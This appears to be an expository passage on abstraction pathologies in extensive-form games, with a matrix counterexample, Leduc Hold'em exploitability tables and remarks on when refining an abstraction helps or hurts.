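In a two-player zero-sum game, suppose that player 1 uses an abstraction, player 2 sees and does everything the full game allows, and neither forgets what it has learned. Refining player 1's abstraction then never makes its equilibrium policy more exploitable, because solving the abstract game gives player 1 the policy with the best worst-case payoff among those it can express, and refinement only adds to those policies. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) proved this, and *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*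 (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to games like Texas Hold'em. The 2025 theorem states that the finer abstraction is strictly less exploitable, but the proof shows only that it is no more exploitable, and a strict improvement is impossible if the coarser abstraction already gives a perfect policy. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) points out that the guarantee fails if player 2's information is abstracted as well.

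Waugh and colleagues give a small game in which this happens. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the column player receives the negative of each entry.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose an abstraction allows the row player only B and the column player only c. The row player chooses B, which guarantees at least 5 in the full game. If we refine the abstraction to allow A as well, the row player switches to A, because it earns 8 against c. In the full game the column player answers A with d, and the row player gets 0. The refinement hurts the row player because its choice of A relies on the column player being restricted to c.

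Giving the opponent more options can also lower the row player's guarantee. If the column player may use only a and b, every equilibrium policy of the row player guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. With c added, the row player's only equilibrium policy guarantees about 3.27.

The same thing happened in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards (two jacks, two queens and two kings), in which each player has one private card and both share one public card. The game is small enough to calculate exactly how much a policy can lose, called its exploitability, which the table gives in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In the table, "everything" means the player has no abstraction. The other players know only whether the public card matches their own, and some cannot tell all the private cards apart.

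| What player 1 can tell about its own card | What the opponent can tell | Exploitability of player 1's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 219.3 |
| Whether it is a king | Everything | 69.0 |
| Its rank | Everything | 55.2 |
| Whether it is a king | Whether its own card is a king | 272.2 |
| Its rank | The rank of its own card | 359.9 |
| Everything | The rank of its own card | 491.0 |

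Against an unabstracted opponent, each refinement helps, as the theorem requires. When both players move from recognising only kings to recognising every rank, player 1's policy becomes about a third more exploitable. Even the best equilibrium in the finer game has an exploitability of 357.7, so the increase is not due to the solver picking a bad one. Player 1 also does better with no information about its own card before the public card appears and a realistic opponent than with full information and a simplified opponent.

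It is uncertain how often this happens in larger games. Waugh and colleagues expected it to be common, although they noted that the largest abstractions tended to win poker competitions. Fu and colleagues call it rare, and in their experiments a finer abstraction, which kept information from earlier rounds, beat a coarser one even when both players used it. Refining an abstraction partway can be worse than leaving it coarse or refining it further. In a version of Leduc with variable bets, allowing both players only all-in bets gave an exploitability of 238.0. Adding pot-sized bets raised it to 373.3, and adding two further sizes lowered it to 94.0.

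Refining the model can also worsen the 2Hβ bound. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 to state 4, where 1 and 2 behave alike, as do 3 and 4. Merging each pair into one block gives an exact model, so β = 0. If only 3 and 4 are then split, the model must use one transition distribution for the block {1, 2}, whose states now lead to different blocks, and β rises to at least 0.5. The equilibria are no worse than before, but the bound no longer guarantees anything.

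The theorem about refining one side also applies to HighNashSearch's two-player test for deviations. If a program merges states only for the punishers and lets the deviator see the full state, the deviation value it computes can be too high but not too low, and refining the punishers' view can only lower it. A plan that passes the test is therefore safe from profitable deviations, as long as the punishers can act as one player. Merging states for the deviator can instead make the value too low and hide a profitable deviation.

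If the environment is small enough, a designer can measure a policy's exploitability directly. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) evaluates a poker abstraction by solving the abstract game, applying the resulting policy to the full game and computing an exact best response there. This works however the abstraction was made, but it requires a search of the full game for each policy tested.
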